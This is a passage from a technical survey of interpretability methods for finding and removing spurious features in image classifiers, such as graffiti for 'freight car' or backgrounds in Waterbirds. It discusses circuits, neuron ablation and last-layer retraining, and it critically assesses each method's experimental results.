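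Cohen and colleagues applied this to classifiers for 40 facial attributes, which shared all their weights except those in the last layer, using 400 pictures for each. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the predictions, but changing a picture to lower one score had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, yet they had a high relative change. A search based on correlated predictions would have wrongly flagged "male" and "big nose" and missed the link between "pointy nose" and "smiling".

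To check that the method detects a known fault, they built a biased smiling classifier by adding 0.3 times the arched-eyebrows score to the smiling score. On the example picture, the relative change between smiling and arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was a very easy test, because the arched-eyebrows classifier measured exactly the feature they had added. They also found that relations vary from picture to picture. Of two faces that the network classified as having a pointy nose, only one showed a link with smiling, and an average over hundreds of faces could hide such differences.

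They also tested three bird classifiers on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Separate classifiers for water and land served as the second classifier in each comparison. One bird classifier had standard training, another used GroupDRO, which minimises the error on the worst-performing group, and the last used Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to pictures the model misclassified after a first round of training. The AUC, measured on pictures chosen for their misleading backgrounds, is the probability that a random waterbird gets a higher waterbird score than a random landbird.

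| Training | Relative change with water | Relative change with land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Across the three classifiers, weaker links to the background went with higher accuracy. That is encouraging, but three classifiers are a small sample, and the reduction in link strength doesn't closely match the reduction in errors. GroupDRO removed most of the errors but reduced the link with water by less than a third.

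Part of the problem may be the autoencoder, which Cohen and colleagues say had difficulty altering the features of birds. A feature that the autoencoder can't change will never show up as spurious. The name of the second classifier can also be misleading. In their example, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both give lower scores to images with beaches. Removing a beach would change both scores, which might look like evidence that the cow classifier uses features of chickens.

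Counterfactual alignment comes closer than FSCA to measuring reliance, but it takes a few seconds per picture on a single graphics processor. At three seconds each, 400 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take two weeks. FSCA's list of suspicious pairs could narrow down which classes to test, and the changed pictures would then show whether the outputs for "reel" and "coho" both depend on the fisherman.

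### Comparing classes with words

Both methods need a second output or classifier that responds to the spurious feature, so they would not detect that the "fire truck" output responds to firefighters if no other output did. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with BEE, originally called WASP, which compares each class with a list of words.

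BEE uses CLIP, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers in a common space, so a photograph of a fire truck lies near the words "fire truck". A classifier built on CLIP needs only one list of weights per class. BEE starts each list at CLIP's numbers for the class name, then trains it on labelled pictures. If the fire truck photographs also show firefighters, training can move the weights towards CLIP's numbers for "firefighter". The auditor looks for this drift.

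1. Caption the training pictures automatically and extract words and short phrases.
2. Use a language model and WordNet to discard anything related to what the classes mean.
3. Score each remaining concept $i$ for each class $k$:

$$s_{k,i} = w_k^{\top} m_i - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} m_i,$$

where $w_k$ is the trained list of weights and $m_i$ is CLIP's list of numbers for the concept.

4. Sort the concepts by score for each class and keep those above the point where the scores level off.

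The subtraction removes concepts that are equally close to every class, but it can keep concepts shared by several classes because it uses only the least similar class as the reference. If "snow" has a similarity of 0.5 to both "husky" and "shovel" and 0.1 to the least similar class, it scores 0.4 for both. BEE can therefore find features that affect one class or several, and it gives the auditor a name for them straight away.

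To test the results, Păduraru and colleagues generated pictures of an ImageNet class with and without a suspicious concept, 1,000 of each, and checked them by hand. The pictures contained no object from the class that the concept was supposed to trigger. These are the results for the CLIP classifier:

| Picture | Concept added | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong class it should trigger | Predicted as that class |
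|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

In the first result, distraction alone wouldn't explain why the classifier answered "fire truck" in 93% of the pictures, though any large second object might distract it from a peafowl. The shrimp correlation is less clearly spurious, since a shrimp looks something like a lobster and may share real features with it. There are only three cases, all selected by Păduraru and colleagues, so they show that BEE can find serious faults but not how often its suggestions are right.

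Other ImageNet networks were affected too. Adding the firemen reduced accuracy on peafowl from 100% to 30.1% for ResNet50, 55.9% for a large vision transformer and 81.5% for Swin-B, another transformer. These figures count all mistakes, not just "fire truck" predictions, so some of the loss may be ordinary distraction.

The transfer matters because the similarity between two classes may come from CLIP's text rather than from the classifier's training. CLIP learned from captions, and people write "firemen" and "fire truck" together, so the two may have been close before anyone trained the classifier, as they would be in Word2Vec. The score can't separate this earlier similarity from what training added, because it uses the final weights rather than their change from the starting point. Păduraru and colleagues think most of the correlations come from the later training data, because networks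 that never used CLIP are also affected, but they say separating the two sources is still an open problem.

They also tested the concept lists by training classifiers with a penalty that made every class equally similar to each listed concept. On Waterbirds, with every image of a bird on a mismatched background removed from training, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with randomly chosen concepts and 57.9% with BEE's concepts. The gap between the last two suggests that BEE had found concepts that matter. Penalising BEE's concepts helped little on a task of recognising blond hair, where accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

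### From class outputs to hidden neurons

FSCA and BEE both start from classes with names. SemanticLens, the method that represents each neuron by passing its top images through a model such as CLIP, extends the comparison to neurons inside the network. Let $\theta$ be a neuron's list of numbers, $v$ CLIP's list for a concept and $v_0$ its list for an empty caption. The neuron's match with a set of concepts $V$ is

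$$a = \max_{v \in V}\big[\cos(v,\theta) - \cos(v_0,\theta)\big].$$

The auditor calculates $a$ separately for a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. A positive value means that at least one concept on the list describes the neuron better than an empty caption does.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes an audit of the "ox" class in the more accurate ResNet50. Some neurons that contributed to the class matched none of the labels the experimenters had supplied. People inspected these neurons' top images and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The watermark neuron was also important for "safe", "bulletproof vest" and "Lakeland terrier". The audit identified a neuron that these outputs share, whereas FSCA could only have shown that some of them were related.

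The experimenters then generated pictures without oxen and compared their ox scores with those of real ox photographs. For pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone, the AUC was above 0.98, so a random ox photograph scored higher than a random generated picture more than 98% of the time. For pictures that combined all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five classes more than half of the time. Testing one feature at a time would have missed most of this effect.

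The audit was extended to 26 other classes, and neurons for spurious or background features contributed to every one. Snow contributed to "shovel", and children contributed to "screwdriver". FSCA had already linked shovels to snow and several household objects to children in DenseNet-161. The agreement between different methods and networks suggests that these correlations come from ImageNet's photographs rather than a quirk of one network.

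The neurons for Indian people and palm trees were found only because someone examined the neurons that CLIP couldn't label. CLIP can also give a wrong label with high confidence. It too associates Chinese watermarks with cartons, so it could label a neuron "carton" when the neuron's top images contain watermarks, and the neuron could then pass as valid in an audit of that class.

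## Can connections between layers show which features a model relies on?

Two neurons can respond alike because one drives the other, as when a neuron that detects strokes feeds a later neuron that detects writing. They can also respond alike without either affecting the other, either because both receive the same input, as when two class outputs have large weights from one snow neuron, or because they detect different things that happen to appear in the same pictures.

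Suppose a husky neuron $d$ detects the dog itself, a snow neuron $s$ detects snow, and the class output is $z = 2d + 0s$. In the available photographs, every husky stands on snow and nothing else does, so both neurons output 1 for huskies and 0 otherwise. All three neurons correlate perfectly, yet deleting the snow neuron changes no score. Other weights would give the same outputs on these photographs:

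| Weight on $d$ | Weight on $s$ | Score, husky on snow | Score, husky on grass | Score, empty snowfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The weights distinguish these four networks, but no functional distance computed from the available photographs can. In the last network, snow even lowers the husky score.

Weights are harder to interpret further from the output, because a neuron's activation affects the output along many paths, whose effects may cancel. If neuron $u$ raises neuron $a$ by 2 and lowers neuron $b$ by 2, and both have a weight of 1 to the output, $u$ has no overall effect on the output despite its strong connections. Researchers therefore often use gradients, which measure how much a small change in one activation changes a later one through all the paths between them. They draw the result as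 a circuit, whose nodes are neurons or features and whose edges are the connections between them.

### Sparse final layers

In the final layer, each class score is a weighted sum, so the weights show influence directly. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons before the output, and each class has a weight for every one. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained neurons and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on its weights $\beta_j$:

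$$\lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j |\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two parts. The absolute values push most weights to exactly zero. The squares spread weight across neurons that duplicate one another. If two exact copies need a total weight of 2, the absolute values add up to 2 however the weight is divided, but the squares add up to 4 for weights of 2 and 0 and only 2 for weights of 1 and 1.

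The nodes in this method are neurons and class outputs, and each edge's strength is its new weight. Wong and colleagues first rescaled the neurons to the same mean and spread to make the weights comparable. They reduced an ImageNet class to about 20 to 30 neurons, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

With only the ten largest weights for each class, the sparse layer still reached 69.8% accuracy, while the original layer dropped to 58.5%. With all the weights except those ten, the sparse layer fell to 10.8% and the original to 55.2%. An auditor who reads only the ten largest weights of an ordinary final layer therefore misses much of what the layer does.

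People also understood the sparse layer better. Participants saw five of a class's neurons with their weights, but not the class's name, and picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

Wong and colleagues then looked for features that two classes share. They showed people photographs from both classes that strongly activated the same neuron, and asked what the photographs had in common and whether the shared feature belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Unlike Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis, this method identifies the neuron that links the two classes.

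Participants judged several patterns spurious, including a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues edited these two into photographs of other things, the sparse model consistently changed its prediction to the expected class, but the original model did so only in some cases. The sparse layer belongs to a new model, which may depend heavily on a neuron that the original used only a little. Researchers can therefore use the sparse layer's weights to choose what to test in the original model, but not to establish what that model relies on.

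### Concepts and groups of neurons

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, extended the search to earlier layers. Their nodes are clusters of similar image regions, which they call concepts, and they calculate the edges as follows.

1. Cut a class's photographs into regions by clustering the network's own activations. At each layer, cluster the regions from all the photographs. The centre of each cluster is a node.
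2. For a concept in an earlier layer, train a linear classifier to tell its regions from random images. This gives a direction in the layer's activations that points towards the concept.
3. Take the regions of a concept in a later layer. For each one, calculate whether a small step in that direction in the earlier layer would bring the later activations closer to the later concept's centre.
4. The strength of the edge is the share of regions for which it would.

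This share doesn't measure the size of the effect. An earlier concept that affects every region very slightly gets an edge of 1, while one that strongly affects 60% of the regions gets 0.6.

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts on 50 ImageNet classes by suppressing one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. To test the edges, they averaged the strengths along all the paths from a concept to the class output. The network tended to give higher class scores to the regions of concepts with stronger paths. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that weakening a particular edge would change the prediction.

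In a VGG16 network, two concepts in late layers strongly influenced the "tow truck" class. One was the truck, and the other combined roads, trees, people and the car being towed. Unlike a tree, a towed car is reasonable evidence for a tow truck, but the edge from the combined concept to the class can't separate their influence because both belong to the same node.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, used groups of neurons as nodes. For a chosen neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then looked for the neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change that collection most. There are too many possible sets to try, so they ranked the earlier neurons by a score called integrated gradients. If an earlier activation is $x$ and the later neuron responds with $y(x)$, the score for one patch is

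$$T = x \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y'\!\left(\tfrac{n}{N}\,x\right),$$

which multiplies $x$ by the average slope of $y$ on the way from zero to $x$. Averaging helps when a neuron has a threshold. Suppose the later neuron is silent until $x$ passes 1 and then rises one for one. At $x=3$ it outputs 2, so removing $x$ would cost 2. The slope at $x=3$ alone would give a score of 3, while the average slope gives about 2.

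Cao and colleagues grouped neurons that respond to similar patches. They calculated the strength of the edge between two groups by scaling each score between their members by the total for the later neuron, then adding up the results. Larger groups can therefore have stronger edges simply because they contain more neurons.

Removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number at random, and in one late layer of GoogLeNet accuracy fell to nearly zero. When Cao and colleagues removed single neurons, the scores correlated above 0.6 with the change in the later neuron's top patches in every layer tested. The correlation was weaker when they removed larger sets, which suggests that the effects of several neurons don't simply add up.

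Cao and colleagues used the circuits to study photographs that ResNet50 had wrongly labelled "bee". Earlier work had linked the mistake to flower petals by looking for common words in automatic captions, which shows only that petals and the prediction occur together. In a late layer, Cao and colleagues found groups of neurons for petals, green backgrounds and bees. Removing either the petal group or the background group changed the prediction from "bee" to something else, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. This is much better evidence than the captions that the model relies on these features. However, a polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups in this method, so removing the petal group may also have removed some evidence for bees.

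### Tracing influence through a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer adds to these lists, which researchers call the residual stream, so information from an early layer can travel unchanged to the end. Within a layer, a step called attention moves information between patches, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each patch separately.

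*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to trace influence along this stream. Its nodes are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations using a few features from a long list. The method averages each feature's activation over the patches, and has an extra node in each layer for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The strength of the edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is approximately

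$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. If $u$ is 3 units above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the class score, the edge has a strength of 3. It estimates how much of the class score $u$ contributes by way of $d$.

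To build a circuit, the method picks the few features in the last layer that contribute most to the class score. It then picks the features in the previous layer with the strongest edges to those, and repeats this step back to the first layer. A circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green, adds features for round shapes around the middle of the network, and ends with a feature for that kind of apple. In most layers, the strongest edges connect features that write almost the same direction into the stream. Many edges therefore carry a feature forward without building anything new from it.

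The main test of a circuit is its faithfulness. The experimenters keep the circuit's features, replace all the others with their medians, and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{everything kept}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

If the scores are 8 for the circuit, 2 with nothing kept and 10 with everything kept, faithfulness is 75%. These are the results for 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

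| Network | Random features | Features chosen by the method | Neurons chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 30.2% | 94.1% | 61.4% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 85.1% | 42.8% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 82.3% | 32.4% |

The circuits capture far more of the class score than random features do. But each figure combines results from circuits of many sizes, up to one that contains every feature. The 94.1% figure doesn't apply to the circuits people examine, which keep only three nodes per layer.

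A second test examined the links inside the circuit. The experimenters removed the circuit's features from one layer and measured how far its features in later layers fell. The average fall in ViT was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits, which is a smaller advantage than in the first test.

### Graffiti on freight cars

The experimenters then examined seven ImageNet classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported as having spurious correlations. For "freight car", they built a circuit from one photograph. The freight-car feature near the output received input from features for graffiti, containers and wheels. They identified one spurious feature in the circuit for each class and ablated it:

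| Class | Feature ablated |
|---|---|
| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder |
| Koala | Eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | Water jet |
| Hard disc | Label |
| Gondola | Houses or river |
| Racket | Tennis court or player |

To measure reliance, they calculated an AUC, which is how often the network gives a higher class score to a picture of the class than to a picture that shows only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, so the network put about a third fewer pairs in the wrong order. SpuFix, a correction that Neuhaus and colleagues derived from all of a class's training images, reached 0.917, so a single feature found in a single photograph gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

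This is strong evidence that the edges from those features influenced the freight-car score. It would be stronger if the experimenters had separately ablated the container or wheel feature for comparison, since removing any input to the score might change the AUC. They also knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how often someone would recognise an unfamiliar spurious feature in a circuit.

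Overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%, a difference of about 50 photographs in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000. The seven classes supply only 350 of the photographs in that set, so the loss would be serious if most of it came from those classes.

### Reading circuits from the weights

The freight-car circuit applies to one photograph, but Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, aimed for a circuit that describes the network in general. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs of a vision transformer using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

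The nodes are these features. Let $E_t$ be the direction that a later feature $t$ reads, and $D_s^{\,l}$ the direction that an earlier feature $s$ writes at layer $l$. The raw weight of the edge adds up what $s$ writes in the layers between them and measures how well it matches what $t$ reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{l} D_s^{\,l}\Big)\cdot E_t$$

If $s$ writes $(2, 1)$ in total and $t$ reads $(1, 1)$, the weight is 3. If $t$ reads $(1, -2)$, the weight is 0, so $t$ does not respond to what $s$ writes.

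Thousands of features share the same stream, so two of them can have a large raw weight between them by accident, even if they are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the raw weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. A raw weight of 3 becomes 0.03 if the features are active together 1% of the time, while a raw weight of 0.5 becomes 0.10 if they are active together 20% of the time.

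They call the resulting circuit "input-invariant", but only the raw weights are. The final edges also depend on how often two features are active together, which depends on the pictures, just as a functional distance does.

To test the edges, they took 50 random ImageNet classes and replaced the ten features with the strongest edges in each class's circuit with their average activations. They also tried choosing the ten features in other ways. The table shows accuracy:

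| Network | No ablation | Random features | Raw weight only | Joint activation only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 66% | 60% | 62% | 44% |

The combined edges found the most important features in all three networks. The comparison with joint activation is more informative than the one with random features, many of which may be unrelated to the class. It shows that the weights add information that the activations alone don't contain. The gap is large for CLIP and the supervised ViT but only 10 points for DINO. Small differences in this table may not mean much, because CLIP's accuracy rose by 6 points when Chen and colleagues ablated random features.

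They also used gradients to trace circuits for individual pictures, and tested this method on Waterbirds with a classifier built on CLIP. They compared the circuits for pictures with water and land backgrounds, kept the features that appeared in both, and ablated the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds against land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds against land fell from 98% to 95%. A general shift towards answering "waterbird" would also raise the first figure and lower the second. Results for landbirds against water would help rule this out.

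### What counts as an unbiased setting?

Chen and colleagues use the general circuit to flag spurious features automatically. They start with the feature that most influences a class's score, and compare the strength of each edge leading to it with how often the two features are active in the same picture of the class. They sort the earlier features into three kinds:

- Strong edge, often active together: causal.
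- Weak edge, often active together: common in pictures of the class but of little use for recognising it.
- Strong edge, rarely active together: spurious.

The rule is based on the idea that a model shouldn't depend on something that seldom accompanies the class in an unbiased setting. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both results match earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues. But two classes with known answers can't show how many false alarms the rule would raise across all 1,000 classes.

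For the unbiased setting, Chen and colleagues combined pictures of the class from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. Using more sources should dilute the biases of any one collection, but the model learned the correlation from ImageNet, which may still make up most of the combined set. If graffiti appeared in 40% of 1,000 freight-car pictures from ImageNet and 5% of 100 pictures from elsewhere, it would still appear in 37% of the combined set. LVIS and Visual Genome also aren't independent of each other, because both draw on COCO, a collection of photographs from Flickr.

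Even a perfectly representative set of photographs wouldn't solve the problem, because how often a feature appears with a class doesn't determine whether it is part of what the class means. Nearly every freight car stands on rails, so if the model relied on rails, the rule would label them causal, although an empty track is not a freight car. The rule would probably label the fisherman holding a tench causal for the same reason. Conversely, a male hummingbird's bright throat is part of the bird but is missing from many photographs, so the rule could label it spurious.

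The rule can also miss rare features. Chen and colleagues wanted to screen out, as accidents, pairs of features that have a large raw weight but are seldom active together. Their correction shrinks the edges between such features, but it also shrinks the edge of a rare watermark. A watermark on one picture in a thousand would need an enormous raw weight to be noticed.

Chen and colleagues say the method finds spurious correlations without human annotation, but someone still has to look at the images that most activate a flagged feature to learn that it responds to graffiti.

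### How complete are the circuits?

Both transformer methods simplify attention, which is how information about graffiti in one patch reaches the rest of the image. The transcoder imitates only the MLPs, so its edges reflect attention indirectly. Gradients in the residual replacement model pass through attention, but the circuit doesn't show which patches exchanged information. Averaging over patches also hides where a feature was, so a circuit with features for "wheel" and "container" can't distinguish a container on wheels from a container beside a car.

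A circuit from one photograph may also omit features that matter in another. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cautions that a model can process pictures of the same class through different pathways, and that averaging their circuits may not give a meaningful result. But the graffiti ablation worked across many pictures, so at least that pathway was common.

Redundancy can hide a feature completely. Suppose two graffiti features $u_1$ and $u_2$ feed a freight-car feature that can't rise above 1:

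$$d = \min(1,\; u_1+u_2)$$

When both features are at 1, a small change in either leaves $d$ at 1, so both edges have a strength of zero. Ablating either feature alone also leaves $d$ at 1, because the other is enough. The circuit would leave out graffiti, even though ablating both would reduce $d$ from 1 to 0.

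## Does removing the suspect neurons remove the reliance?

If a classifier relies on a watermark through a particular neuron, removing that neuron should reduce the watermark's effect on the classifier's output. This tests reliance more directly than measuring a distance or a correlation, but the result depends on the removal method.

One way to remove a neuron is to fix its activation in the trained network, usually at zero. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 4 and a weight of 2 to some class. Setting its activation to zero lowers that class's score by 8 on a typical picture, with or without a watermark. Setting it to its average avoids this side effect, although *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports no difference between the two when removing spurious parts of CLIP. The other way is to leave the neuron out and retrain the last layer on the remaining ones. The new classifier may rely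 less on the watermark, but this doesn't show how much the old one relied on that neuron.

### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually judge removal by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the lowest accuracy on any of its four combinations of bird and background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, give these figures for a ResNet18:

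| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,518 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 185 | 78% |
| Waterbird on land | 55 | 46% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 91% |

The worst-group accuracy is 46%. Average accuracy is 84% on the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on each background. If the test pictures had the same mix as the training pictures, the average would be about 96%, and the problem would be easy to miss.

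Le and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on a version of the dataset with no correlation between bird and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 83%, because waterbirds are harder to recognise on any background. Removing all reliance on the background should therefore bring worst-group accuracy to roughly 83%.

### Leaving out watermark detectors

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues tried removing watermark-detecting neurons from a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet. Such neurons can survive fine-tuning, and the researchers wanted to keep them out of classifiers that people build from such networks. They ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by how well each one distinguishes pictures with Chinese watermarks from pictures without, then left out the most sensitive ones and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories.

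Leaving out 0.5% of the neurons, about 11 of 2,208, greatly reduced the watermark sensitivity of the most sensitive new class output. Leaving out up to 10% did not significantly affect accuracy.

The method takes little compute and seems worth using, but the test was easy to pass. Each new class output is a weighted sum of the remaining neurons, so removing the neurons that best detect watermarks is bound to make the outputs worse at detecting them. Bykov and colleagues measured how well the outputs detect watermarks, but not how many watermarked pictures the classifier got wrong. It's also unsurprising that accuracy held steady, since a wide layer can often lose far more than 10% of its neurons at random with little effect on accuracy if the last layer is retrained.

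### "Fishing" and "purple" neurons

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used automatic labels to choose which neurons to remove. To label a neuron, their program captions the images that activate it most and uses a language model to suggest what the captions have in common. The program then generates new images for each candidate description and chooses a description based on the neuron's responses to them.

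They applied it to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset into ten kinds of land cover. The most common label in the last block of layers was "fishing", which covered 41.65% of the neurons. "Pink" and "purple" together covered 29.74%. None of these labels seems relevant to land cover, so both groups of neurons looked spurious.

| Neurons removed | Average accuracy | Classes with 0% accuracy |
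|---|---|---|
| None | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Fishing" | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Pink" and "purple" | 24.33% | 6 of 10 |

Removing the 850 or so "fishing" neurons left the accuracy on every class exactly the same. If they had been active but redundant, removing that many would probably have changed at least a few predictions. More likely, they hardly respond to satellite images. The program had chosen their top images from a mixture that included ImageNet photographs, so the label may describe what activates them in pictures the classifier was not meant to classify.

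Bai and colleagues conclude that pink and purple are spuriously correlated with the six classes that fell to zero. The result shows that the classifier needs these neurons, but not that an irrelevant colour is the reason. If the "fishing" neurons are silent, the pink and purple ones make up about half of the remaining neurons, and removing a random half of those might also ruin the classifier. Bai and colleagues did not run that comparison on EuroSAT.

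A test on another network, Tile2Vec, which processes aerial images, removed neurons whose descriptions resembled no other neuron's. Removing half of one layer this way, without retraining the classifier trained on the network's output, cut accuracy from 71.6% to 49.5%. Removing a random half cut it to 47.0%, so most of the loss did not depend on which neurons were removed. Retraining the classifier after removing the chosen half brought accuracy back to 71.5%, so the measured loss depends heavily on whether the classifier is retrained.

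### Scoring neurons by location

If the spurious feature occupies a known part of the picture, one can choose neurons without naming them. Le and colleagues make a heat map for each neuron and keep only its strongest region. Their neuron spurious score is the share of that region that falls on the spurious feature, averaged over pictures:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

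Here $b_{ij}$ is 1 wherever the heat map of neuron $i$ is strong on picture $j$, $m_j$ is 1 wherever the spurious feature is, and the inner sums run over pixels. If the strong region covers 40 grid squares and 30 of them lie on the feature, the score for that picture is 0.75. Scores aren't comparable between datasets, because a randomly placed heat map would overlap a background that fills most of the picture far more than it would a small sticker.

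Le and colleagues tested the score on skin photographs from the ISIC archive. Nearly half of the benign training pictures contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. A ResNet18 trained on these pictures recognised 57% of malignant test pictures without a patch and 37% of those with one inserted. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 from the class outputs raised the 37% to 40%.

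Even that small gain may not mean the network relies less on the patch. Accuracy on malignant pictures without a patch also rose, to 59%, and accuracy on benign pictures without one fell from 92% to 90%. A slight shift towards answering "malignant" would explain all three changes. The accuracy gap between malignant pictures with and without a patch is a more direct sign of reliance, and it only narrowed from 20 points to 19.

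Retraining the last layer worked much better. The method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which fits new weights to pictures balanced across the groups, reached a worst-group accuracy of 71%. But the average spurious score of the neurons the layer used barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The new classifier avoided most of the errors but still used neurons that respond to the patch. PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network, reached 73% and lowered the average score to 0.18.

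Vision transformers had no clear set of patch neurons to remove. Their heat maps were more spread out, and their average score on ISIC was only 0.23. Retraining the last layer still raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%.

Better information about location doesn't solve the problem. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used outlines of the birds in Waterbirds to measure whether each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons depends more on the bird or on the background. They kept the 100 that depend most on the bird and trained a new linear classifier on the usual biased pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.7%, while a classifier that used all the neurons but was trained on pictures with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%. Discarding 95% of the neurons closed only a third of the gap,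 so the remaining 100 evidently still carried enough information about the background for the classifier to rely on it. The same selection lowered accuracy with DINOv2, a vision transformer.

Both scores require someone to mark the spurious feature in the pictures. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look instead for neurons that are more active when the network is wrong. For each class and neuron, they calculate

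$$\delta = \text{median activation on misclassified pictures} - \text{median activation on correct ones},$$

then set neurons with a positive $\delta$ to zero and retrain the last layer. If a land neuron typically has an activation of 3 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.5 on correctly classified ones, its $\delta$ is 2.5 and the method removes it. They prove that this brings a simplified linear model closer to an unbiased one. In a real network, errors have other causes too, and a neuron that responds to blur might be removed because blurred birds are hard to recognise.

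Correlations between neurons may also affect what the new layer learns. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) replaces the neurons with uncorrelated combinations of them that have equal variance before fitting the last layer. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for several retraining methods, but made a significant difference in almost none of the tests on other datasets.

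### Suppressing combinations of neurons

SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues developed for ImageNet, reduces the effect of particular combinations of neurons on one class without deleting any neurons.

1. For each training picture of a class, multiply every last-layer neuron's activation by its weight to that class. This gives each neuron's contribution to the class score.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the combinations of contributions that vary most across those pictures. One combination for "freight car" turned out to track graffiti.
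3. Write the class score $z_k$ as a constant plus the contributions $\alpha_{k,l}$ of these combinations.
4. Have people identify the spurious combinations, and subtract their contributions whenever they are positive:

$$z_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k}\max\{\alpha_{k,l}(x),\,0\}$$

If the freight car score is 12 and the graffiti combination contributes 5 of that, the corrected score is 7. If the combination contributes −2, the score stays the same. Other classes can still use the same neurons, so the correction avoids some of the damage that deleting them would cause.

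The second step depends on relations between neurons, since the combinations come from a table of how the neurons' contributions vary together. One person looked through ten combinations for each class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the suspicious ones. The two agreed that 322 combinations, in 230 classes, were spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues found these combinations in a ResNet50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to pictures, because images generated with it are easier to interpret. To correct another network, they look for the combination of its neurons that varies most closely with the original combination across the class's training pictures.

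The test of the correction uses 75 photographs collected for each of 100 classes, all showing the spurious feature without the object. As in the graffiti test, the AUC measures how well the network separates these photographs from ones that do show the object.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
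| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
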